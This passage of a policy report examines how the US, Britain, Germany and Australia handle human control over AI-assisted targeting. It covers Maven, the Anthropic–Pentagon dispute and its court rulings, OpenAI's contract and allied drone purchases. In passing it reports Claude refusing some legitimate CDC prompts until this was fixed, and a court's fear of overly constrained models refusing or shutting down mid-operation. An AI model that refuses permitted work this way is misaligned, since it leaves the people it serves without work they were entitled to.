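Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. An army can therefore change how people choose targets by changing its planning software, without revising the directive or modifying any drone.

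The most important American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and now gives commanders a digital map and tools for finding and proposing targets. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", which gives it steadier funding.

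*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), by two researchers at Georgetown University, reports that a 20-person team from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Most of the 1,980 people no longer needed probably gathered, copied and passed on information and never approved an attack, but some of them would have handled a file closely enough to notice that something was wrong with it.

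The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began in February 2026. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs inside Maven, helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

This pace doesn't prove that officers approved targets without looking at them. A single office handling every attack would have had 86 seconds for each, while 50 teams sharing the work equally would have had 72 minutes. Staff may also have examined many targets weeks before the war. To judge how much control people had, outsiders would need to know how many officers approved strikes, how long they spent on each and how often they rejected what the software proposed. None of those figures is public.

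Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Iranian state media said the strike killed at least 168 children, according to a CNN report carried by ABC17 News, while Wondrasek gives a reported estimate of 120. NOTUS says the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Some congressional Democrats have asked whether AI was partly to blame, and the Pentagon has announced an investigation.

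It isn't established that Maven proposed the school as a target, and armies hit the wrong buildings because of old information long before they had AI. But a careful human check is meant to catch mistakes like an outdated label, and a system that turns labels into targets more quickly leaves people less time to catch them.

Military leaders insist that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the Middle East, wrote during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He also wrote that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Another Pentagon official went further, telling NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The directive does not require this, and the Navy's Phalanx guns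 can fire automatically. The statement may be a sincere promise about current practice, but the department could abandon that practice without changing its policy.

Newer software may again shorten the time people have to think. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that uses AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a Washington hearing where critics argued that targeting could become too fast for people to check. Units also have bureaucratic reasons to use such tools. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports that, under the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, military exercises that don't include AI can face a review by budget officials.

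Some proposed remedies would deliberately slow a process that the military is trying to speed up. Wondrasek relays three from Eli Talbert: the analyst who finds a target shouldn't be the commander who authorises the attack, the software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first opinion, and the analyst should write a sentence explaining the choice. Hiding the score seems especially useful, because someone who has already seen "97% confident" will find it hard to form an independent view.

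A broader remedy would be to apply the weapons rules to the software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that American regulations should treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the new directive did this, a successor to Maven could face the senior reviews that Maven avoids because it is currently classed as planning software. The directive could then tighten human control even if it relaxed the rules for drones.

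### Fewer people to test and review

Human control also depends on officials who have enough time and staff to enforce the rules. An audit found that only three of the ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office were filled. A proposal would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds.

Directive 3000.09 gives the testing office much of the work. The office sets standards for realistic trials of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes, and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards. It decides what data the services must collect once a weapon is in use and how they test later software changes. It also belongs to the working group that helps senior officials review autonomous weapons.

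The Pentagon's AI office has to turn the department's ethical principles into testable requirements. One principle is that people must be able to disengage a system that acts in unintended ways. To check this, a tester needs to know how quickly the operator must be able to stop the system, whether the stop command has to work under jamming, and how often the command may fail. If the office lacks people to write down these details, the principle can remain in force while nobody finds out whether a weapon meets it.

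A smaller office doesn't necessarily weaken testing, because the armed services run many trials themselves and software can automate some of the work. But the services and their suppliers both want a weapon to pass, and the operational testing office exists partly to give a judgement independent of them. The cuts would also come as the Pentagon is buying far more autonomous systems. The Brennan Center puts the department's 2026 request for such systems at $13.4 billion. These purchases would give each member of the testing office more to review even without the cuts.

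Overworked reviewers can delay weapons or examine them less carefully. The administration has made clear that it is impatient with delay, so careful reviewers would be under pressure to work faster. This kind of loosening wouldn't show up in a comparison of the 2012, 2023 and future directives.

### The reasons on record

The directive itself has changed little so far. The targeting doctrine goes further, at least in what it foresees, and the largest changes have been in the software and staffing around the rules. Officials and senators gave these explanations:

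| Document | Bearing on human control | Reasons given | Place of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Kept the old standard, added checks and widened one exemption | Ten-year deadline, technology, changes in the department, security | No seat on the review group |
| Feinberg's Maven memo, March 2026 | Steady funding for software already used in every command | Stable resources for commanders to fight and win wars | Palantir is the supplier |
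| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Foresees AI starting actions under human monitoring | Years of study, lessons from operations, progress in AI | None reported |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Orders a new directive | Competitors, bureaucracy, dependence on single suppliers | Partners whose best models the military should adopt quickly |
| Senate committee's bill, June 2026 | Would write human judgment into law | AI outpacing the law, adversaries' new weapons | None reported |

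On their face, these reasons favour the state-driven account. Officials repeatedly mentioned adversaries and military operations, and a bureaucratic deadline determined the timing of the 2023 revision. None of these documents is known to record a company asking for less human approval.

Progress in AI, though, is a reason that fits both accounts. It can mean that China has better AI, or that an American company has shown officials something their own staff can't match. Every combatant command was already using Maven before the Pentagon approved the new targeting doctrine. In March 2025 the Pentagon had also launched Thunderforge, a project to bring AI into military planning, and hired Scale AI to lead the work. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which, according to Just Security, AI agents would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. The doctrine reportedly describes a similar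 future.

The order of events suggests that officials wrote the doctrine partly around tools they had already bought, but it doesn't show that Palantir or Scale AI asked for the change. The Joint Staff's several years of study may well have begun before Thunderforge, and the Pentagon started Project Maven itself. A military that adopts software able to propose targets needs some doctrine for using it, whether the idea for the software came from a company or from the military.

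Lobbying records are limited evidence of what rules companies want. American companies that lobby the federal government have to disclose the subjects they raised and the bodies they contacted, but not the wording they wanted. A filing that mentioned Directive 3000.09 could come from a company seeking looser rules, clearer definitions or stricter tests that its rivals would fail. The 2023 letter to Lloyd Austin from investors and defence companies is more informative because it sets out their requests, which were about money and purchasing.

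Consultations leave even less of a public record. When a civilian agency writes a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft and accept public comments, so anyone can see which companies asked for which changes. Federal law exempts military functions from that procedure. Hegseth's staff can discuss a draft of the new directive with any company, and the public may see only the finished text.

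## What happened when a seller refused: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to lift its bans on using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The pressure for less human control over lethal force came from the customer, not from the company as the seller-driven account would lead us to expect.

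### From contract to ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements of the same size that month.

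Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for the military to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it never allowed the two uses that later caused the dispute. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow them. The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years and gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

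In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for military staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a new clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from." He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.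 Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal decision on March 3. Yet on March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

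### What each side argued

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly on practical grounds. Amodei told Michael that Claude's training and testing showed it could not yet do the job reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values." That objection would remain even if testing showed that a better model was reliable enough.

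The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that elected leaders and the chain of command should make the decisions within those limits. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier that can forbid one lawful use today might forbid another during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

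As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander under attack might have to wait for the company's answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage terms. Amodei said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

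Anthropic and the Pentagon could have parted normally, because Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and the Pentagon was free to choose one. They disagreed much more about who could rule out autonomous weapons in advance. American policy doesn't prohibit such weapons, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not have kept it out of them. But Lin's account of the negotiations mentions no plan to have Claude run a weapon. The Pentagon wanted to keep that option open, which doesn't mean it had decided to remove human control from any particular attack.

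### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The label under a law on Pentagon supply chains, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The label under a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
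| Early ruling | Suspended the measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the label on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Struck down the measures on August 27 | Upheld the label by 2–1 on September 25 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but the appeals court rejected that claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

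The judges also saw the technical danger differently. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Lin, however, found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government had first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

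The majority's worry is still partly justified despite Lin's finding, because a company can train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A refusal during a battle could be far more serious. But any company's model carries this risk, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

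For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court for a rehearing. Anthropic says in its petition that the September ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. No decision had become public by early December.

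### What the rivals signed

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It had been expanding its military work for some time. On February 6, before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, it had agreed in writing to a broader version of its 2025 contract.

A copy of that broader contract calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely turns down a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon released the copy after a lawsuit seeking only final contracts. OpenAI says the copy is an early draft and that the company had the phrase removed. A government lawyer confirmed that the copy was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The phrase is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't establish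 that OpenAI agreed to it.

OpenAI published part of the agreement it announced in February. The agreement allows the company's models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says this refers to the rules in force when it signed, so the restriction would still apply if the Pentagon later relaxed its policy.

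Even so, the clause adds little to what the Pentagon already had to do. The main policy in force at the time, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, didn't require a person to approve each strike, so a weapon that passed the Pentagon's own reviews could choose its targets without obviously breaking the agreement. Anthropic's restriction, by contrast, ruled out lethal autonomous warfare even where Pentagon policy allowed it.

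OpenAI also described technical safeguards. Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so his opinion deserves some caution. Anthropic's own limit was also only a promise from the customer, and Anthropic could not have detected a breach by watching how the military used Claude.

Less is known about the other companies' terms. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release their contracts for classified work. If officials have followed Hegseth's January order, new contracts allow any lawful use.

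The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The work on Maven, the targeting software the military had used with Claude in the Iran war, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as a success. On his timetable, the move would take about seven months, slightly longer than the six Trump and Hegseth had allowed.

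Rivals took the work, but many people in the industry opposed the punishment. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

### NSPM-11 makes suppliers easier to replace

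Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake to depend on any single model, because the leading company can change from month to month. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, applied the same idea across the national security agencies. The White House gave them 120 days to update their buying rules so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies.

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House.

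The ban on blocking use makes sense if it refers to a hidden switch, because an army can't rely on software that its maker could turn off during a battle. A contract term that rules out one kind of use is different, since the software keeps working and the customer knows the limit beforehand. Breaking Defense reads the memorandum as ending contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, but the wording is less definite. It refers to repeated conduct, so a company that asked for one limit before signing might be safe, though few suppliers will want to take that risk.

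*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the memorandum as partly a restraint on AI, since it requires rigorous testing and forbids unlawful surveillance. The government sets these limits for itself, as the Pentagon wanted, and they don't meet Anthropic's objections. The company was worried about surveillance that the law might allow, and the memorandum leaves autonomous weapons to the new version of Directive 3000.09.

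Having several suppliers could in principle strengthen human control. If one company's model often mistook buses for military trucks, officials could switch to a better one. But they could also replace a company that asks for stricter limits. In the invented tender, the army could reject any bid that offered too little human control. Under Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule, the Pentagon instead rejects suppliers that insist on limits beyond those in the law. The Pentagon can still limit how it uses a model, but companies can no longer compete by offering stricter limits in the contract.

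### Google's exit from Maven

Google had refused military work in 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter protesting its work on Project Maven. That June the company said it would not renew the contract, which expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Other contractors continued the work, and Palantir became the main supplier. Google's departure may have delayed the programme while new engineers learned the job, but any delay was temporary. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which later spread to every combatant command.

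Google removed the pledge against weapons from its principles in February 2025. Its leaders said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Five months later the company signed its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. Google's explanation could fit the state-driven account, because it points to rival countries, or the seller-driven one, because Google was also competing with American companies that had fewer qualms about military work.

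Google chose to leave under pressure from its staff, and the government didn't punish it, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military under its existing limits. In both cases the Pentagon found another company, so neither refusal kept the technology out of military hands for long.

### Who pushed, and what competition added

The state-driven account explains the start of the dispute better. The Pentagon asked for the change, set the deadline and threatened the company that resisted. Nothing Lin writes suggests that OpenAI, xAI or Google had asked for the "all lawful uses" clause. The three companies responded to what the Pentagon wanted, as the state-driven account predicts.

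Competition mattered more to the outcome. If all four companies with 2025 agreements had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own model, find a weaker one elsewhere, or use the Defense Production Act. With at least two willing rivals, it needed only about seven months to switch. This supports a weaker form of the seller-driven account, in which competition could reduce limits even if no company asked for fewer, because the Pentagon could take its business to a company that accepted its terms.

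The government's punishment may discourage future refusals more than the loss of business does. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while the company estimated that all the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least twenty times as much. Competition doesn't explain a penalty of that size. If the higher courts leave Lin's ruling in place, refusing will be much less risky, though a company could still lose its military customers.

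The dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use a general-purpose AI model. It removed a supplier's restriction on what the Pentagon might do later, leaving the Pentagon's own rules as the main protection. It didn't change any weapon's design, and there is no public evidence that it changed who approves a strike. A drone maker faces a different choice, because in designing the hardware and software it decides how much the drone can do without a person.

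The Pentagon's freedom to switch suppliers also depends on whether rivals have an equally good model. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's new model with unusually strong hacking skills, weeks after the government had called the company a security risk. Breaking Defense pointed out that NSPM-11's exceptions leave room for such use. A company whose model the government can't easily replace has more power to insist on limits, at least until a competitor catches up.

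## What allied governments chose from the same industry

Anduril sells to Britain and Australia as well as to the United States. Helsing, a start-up based in Munich, has provided the same attack drone to the German and British armies. If competition among such companies decides how much control people keep, all these customers should be loosening their rules, whereas if governments decide, the rules should vary with each country's politics and the threats it faces.

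### Britain and Asgard

In July 2025 the British Army showed journalists a prototype of Asgard, a network that connects sensors, targeting software and weapons. The software can use information from a drone, a radar or a soldier to identify and rank targets, then suggest weapons to destroy them. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the army, said this used to take "hours or even days" and now takes seconds or minutes, according to *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, an article by the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

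For now, Asgard keeps a person in the loop. But officials suggested this could change, and The i Paper reported that the system could technically run without human oversight. If the report is right, the army is asking for more human control than the system requires, which is modest evidence that it is choosing to limit the system's autonomy.

New and old companies built the prototype together. Calibre Defence's *Project Asgard* reports that Helsing offered its HX-2 attack drone and Altra targeting software, while Anduril's British arm provided its Lattice command network. General Dynamics and CGI, which already worked with the army, also took part. In the same month as the briefing, the defence ministry published a tender for AI software to support targeting decisions. Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* quotes the notice, which focuses on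 the "Decide" part of a cycle that runs from sensing a target to attacking it. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 firms to work on the software over four years, and Computer Weekly reported that Anduril and Helsing were among them.

The order of events gives the seller-driven account some support. Before officials published the tender, they had seen what Anduril and Helsing could do, and both companies won places. But Asgard was the government's own project, and the procurement minister, Maria Eagle, gave a military reason for it, saying in a UK Ministry of Defence press release that Britain was learning from Ukraine "so our frontline personnel can strike further and faster". Asking for software that supports a decision is also different from asking for software that makes it, although a commander with seconds to decide may do little more than accept the software's suggestion.

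Britain wrote its main rules before it unveiled Asgard. In *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence promised to use AI widely but not "for its own sake", and introduced Britain's phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". In *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a directive on how the armed forces adopt AI, the ministry called for "appropriate human oversight" and said it needs assurance that commercial products are safe, reliable and consistent with its ethical principles.

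The change from "involvement" to "oversight" in JSP 936 is poor evidence of a looser rule, because JSP 936 applies the 2022 policy and doesn't replace it. "Oversight" may still sound weaker, since someone can oversee an attack without having chosen the target. Drone Wars UK calls the 2022 phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The reply is that people can control a weapon at several stages. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, covers human involvement over the whole life of a system, from the viewpoint of the ministry's own defence laboratory. This approach is sensible engineering, since a badly designed display can cause even a careful operator to make mistakes. But it also means that officials could count design decisions towards "appropriate" involvement and require less involvement at the moment of attack.

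Companies have plenty of access to policymakers in Britain. Anduril and Palantir have given evidence to Parliament about how quickly AI companies work, and Walker praised the "collaboration between tacticians and technicians" on Asgard. In *Beware the Hype*, Elke Schwarz warned British officials that venture capital could weaken ethical guardrails in defence if governments don't regulate it properly. No published British rule on human control is known to have changed at a company's request, though outsiders can see little of the process. When Drone Wars UK compiled a list of British military AI programmes for *Killing By Code*, the ministry refused to give details.

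### Germany's attack drones

German politicians resisted armed drones for years, and ethical limits on their use were central to a long debate in 2020 and 2021. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed many minds. The Social Democrats had been among the doubters, but Andreas Schwarz, who handles defence budgets for the party, told Defense News, "We have to adapt to the realities that exist in the world" (*Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones*, 2026).

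In April 2025 the parties forming Germany's new government agreed to clear the way for modern military technology, including armed unmanned systems, and called for easier access for start-ups and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Koalitionäre planen mehr neue Militärtechnik* (2025). Later that month the German armed forces announced two contracts for loitering munitions that troops would test. Fiorenza, in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*, reported that one of the drones on order was the HX-2, which Helsing had unveiled only four months before the announcement.

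On February 25, 2026, the German parliament's budget committee approved contracts worth about €268 million each for two drones, Helsing's HX-2 and the Virtus, made by the Berlin start-up Stark Defence. Rheinmetall, Germany's biggest arms company, was due to get the same terms for its own drone a few weeks later. The first drones will go to the German brigade in Lithuania, close to Russia. Connor and Shelton (2026) reported in *Germany news* that General Carsten Breuer, the chief of defence, required them to be ready there by 2027.

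The ministry wanted contract options that would have let Germany spend up to €1.46 billion with Helsing and €2.86 billion with Stark, about €4.3 billion in all. The committee limited the options to about €1 billion for each company, which brings the possible total to roughly €2.5 billion. Lawmakers must also agree before the ministry uses the options. Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* calls this "control-by-instalment".

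The ministry must also report on progress, and it can cancel a contract if a drone fails its qualification tests. Lawmakers approved the Virtus despite failed trials, which gave them reason to set these conditions. According to The Jerusalem Post, the drone missed both of its targets in a trial at a British base in Kenya and failed twice more in a German evaluation at about the same time.

They also worried about the influence of Peter Thiel, the American billionaire who co-founded Palantir and owns part of Stark. Sara Nanni, a Green member of parliament, told AFP that the deal's strategic importance called for careful checks on investors (*German drone deal under scrutiny over Thiel stake in start-up*, 2026). Defence Minister Boris Pistorius replied that Thiel held less than 10% of the company and had no access to its operations, and Stark confirmed this in writing.

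This is the best evidence from the three countries that a government can make competing start-ups accept conditions. But the reported conditions cover cost, readiness and ownership, not who must approve an attack. Just before the vote, IMI, a German group that campaigns against militarisation, complained that the ethical criteria from the earlier drone debate had disappeared. It blamed a broad political wish to make the country ready for war.

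IMI also describes career links between the companies and politics. Gundbert Scherf worked in the defence ministry before he co-founded Helsing. Johannes Arlt, formerly a deputy defence spokesman for the Social Democrats in parliament, joined Stark as a senior vice president in 2025. That November Uwe Horstmann, also of Stark, told a parliamentary committee that a bill to speed up military buying was an important step. His recorded remark did not mention human control. These men had the contacts to influence what Germany bought, but the committee still cut Stark's potential contract far more than Helsing's.

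The German army has its own reasons to want speed. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding oversaw German arms deliveries to Kyiv for years before he became army chief in October 2025. Drawing partly on what he had seen at Ukrainian command posts, he told Reuters that his army wanted AI tools to analyse battlefield data faster than people can, according to The Kathmandu Post's *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making* (2026). In remarks reported by Euronews (2026), he said that forces able to see more and process information faster can act sooner, and that they win.

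#### What Germany forbids

Germany publicly rules out more than Britain does. The federal government's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a written answer to questions from the far-right AfD party, divides weapons into three groups: those with automated functions, those with autonomous functions under human control, and those that are fully autonomous and beyond human control. Germany rejects fully autonomous weapons and wants an international ban on them. It also wants rules for weapons whose autonomous functions remain under human control.

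The government didn't explain where human control ends. According to Defense News, the new drones fly to an area, look for targets, propose them to an operator, and attack once the operator approves. That is plainly human control, but a drone that attacks unless someone objects within ten seconds is harder to classify. A German official could call that an autonomous function under human control, which would exempt the weapon from the proposed ban.

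Some of the other answers were evasive. The AfD asked whether defences would become less effective once enemy swarms grew too large for people to control each response. The government said there was no such danger, because the Bundeswehr always follows the law and its rules of engagement. Asked whether it makes Helsing and Rheinmetall disclose their source code, it said only that its contracts protect key technologies. The government did say that it uses contracts to influence how companies train their AI, which gives it a way to set limits before it receives a weapon.

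Those contracts may matter more over time because, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026), the ministry wants an "innovation clause" that keeps the drones' technology up to date for years. Updates could help a drone recognise civilians or resist jamming, but they could also let it do more without an operator. Lawmakers might not notice that change if the reports they receive cover only cost and reliability. Brink and Stenglin wrote in *KI im Militär* that industry was pushing ahead while the Bundeswehr had already decided to buy loitering munitions but still lacked an AI strategy.

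### Australia's missing standard

Australia's best-known autonomous systems are Boeing's Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet, and Anduril's Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine. Australia's military AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to a set of values and controls proportionate to the risk. The country must also review new weapons to check that their use would be legal. But according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published doctrine doesn't yet specify what standard commanders must meet when AI recommends a target.

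The article imagines an Australian officer in a joint operation who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike on a target proposed by an ally's software. Staff the officer has never met prepared the supporting intelligence, and the military lawyer has 30 of the 90 seconds to give advice. The officer asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, but no written procedure specifies which.

The Cove concludes that Australian commanders serving with allies in practice work to whichever standard the ally has built into its targeting tool. This is one officer's professional argument, not government policy, but it describes how human control could weaken without pressure from a seller or a decision by the Australian government. If the United States buys software that shows commanders a recommendation and a short countdown, an Australian using it gets the same countdown. American officials decided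 which features mattered because the company was competing for an American contract.

The article suggests requiring a second authority for riskier strikes, adding a warning label when an ally supplied the data, and having the lawyer ask whether Australian rules allow the attack, regardless of the partner's standard. It also raises the question of whether Australia should repeat its legal review when a supplier retrains or replaces the AI model. The Pentagon's rule on repeat reviews covers autonomous weapons but not software that only recommends targets.

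### The official wordings

| Source | Wording or position | Any weapon ruled out by name or type? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No |
| Britain, 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Depends on what officials consider appropriate |
| Britain, 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" | Depends on what officials consider appropriate |
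| NATO, 2021, revised 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | No |
| Germany, 2026 | Rejects fully autonomous weapons beyond human control | Yes, though the boundary is unclear |
| Australia, 2026 | Lawful use, values and proportionate controls | Only weapons that would be unlawful |

The American, British and NATO texts all use the word "appropriate" and leave officials to decide how much control is enough. The Cove calls the three "siblings" because they rest on the same law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

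All of the texts would allow a drone that hunts armoured vehicles across ten square kilometres if an operator approved each target. If the drone instead attacked unless the operator objected, the American directive would treat it as autonomous, so it would normally need approval from senior officials. The British phrase would allow it if officials thought that supervision was enough for the setting, which they might for an empty desert but not for a town.

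If the drone then lost all contact after launch, the United States could still approve it. Germany would probably have to reject it because nobody could stop it, unless the government decided that choosing the area and the type of target counted as control. This is the clearest case in which differences in the allies' wording might determine whether a weapon is allowed.

For most other weapons, the procedures for enforcing a policy matter more than the adjectives it uses to describe human control. In the United States, senior reviews can stop an autonomous weapon unless officials waive them. German lawmakers can refuse to release more money. The UK Ministry of Defence says it reports on its use of JSP 936 through Responsible AI Senior Officers. A vague requirement may protect human control better than a firm one if only the vague one is enforced by someone who can stop a purchase.

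### One drone, two customers

Helsing's HX-2 is the closest to a direct comparison because the company has worked with both Britain and Germany. Helsing says that a person "stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions," according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project to improve targeting*. A person in the loop approves an attack, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. Helsing's wording leaves the customer to choose between the two, and both governments currently say that a person approves attacks.

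Germany wants a ban on weapons beyond human control, while British officials have suggested that Asgard may not always keep a person in the loop. Both countries buy from the same seller, so the seller can't explain this difference. German politics explains it better, since the country argued about armed drones for years and its parliament has unusual power over weapons purchases and military deployments.

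The threat a country faces explains its weapons purchases better than it explains its rules on human control. Germany has troops near Russia and has changed what it buys more sharply than the other two countries, yet it has the firmest public limit. Australia is far from any current front line and has the least specific standard. If fear of an enemy directly loosened these rules, Germany should have been the first of the three to drop its objection to fully autonomous weapons.

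However, all three countries are buying or developing more autonomous systems, and British and German commanders praise speed. Competition could be pushing practice toward less human control while the official wording stays the same. Outsiders can't check, because none of the governments has published how long its operators spend on each decision or how often they reject a recommendation.

The sample is also very small, and the countries in it influence one another. Britain and Australia belong to the AUKUS security partnership with the United States, and Germany says NATO's AI principles guide all the alliance's members. When their phrases match, the most likely reason is that officials copied each other. Important requirements are secret. Germany's largest contracts are less than a year old, so rules could still loosen after the drones arrive.

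Accounts from inside armed forces can fill some gaps, but governments often dispute them. The reports about Israel's Lavender system relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Cove notes that the Israeli military called the reported figures "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database that helps human analysts. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement without records Israel hasn't released, so Israel is a poor fourth case for this comparison.

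### Who wanted a treaty

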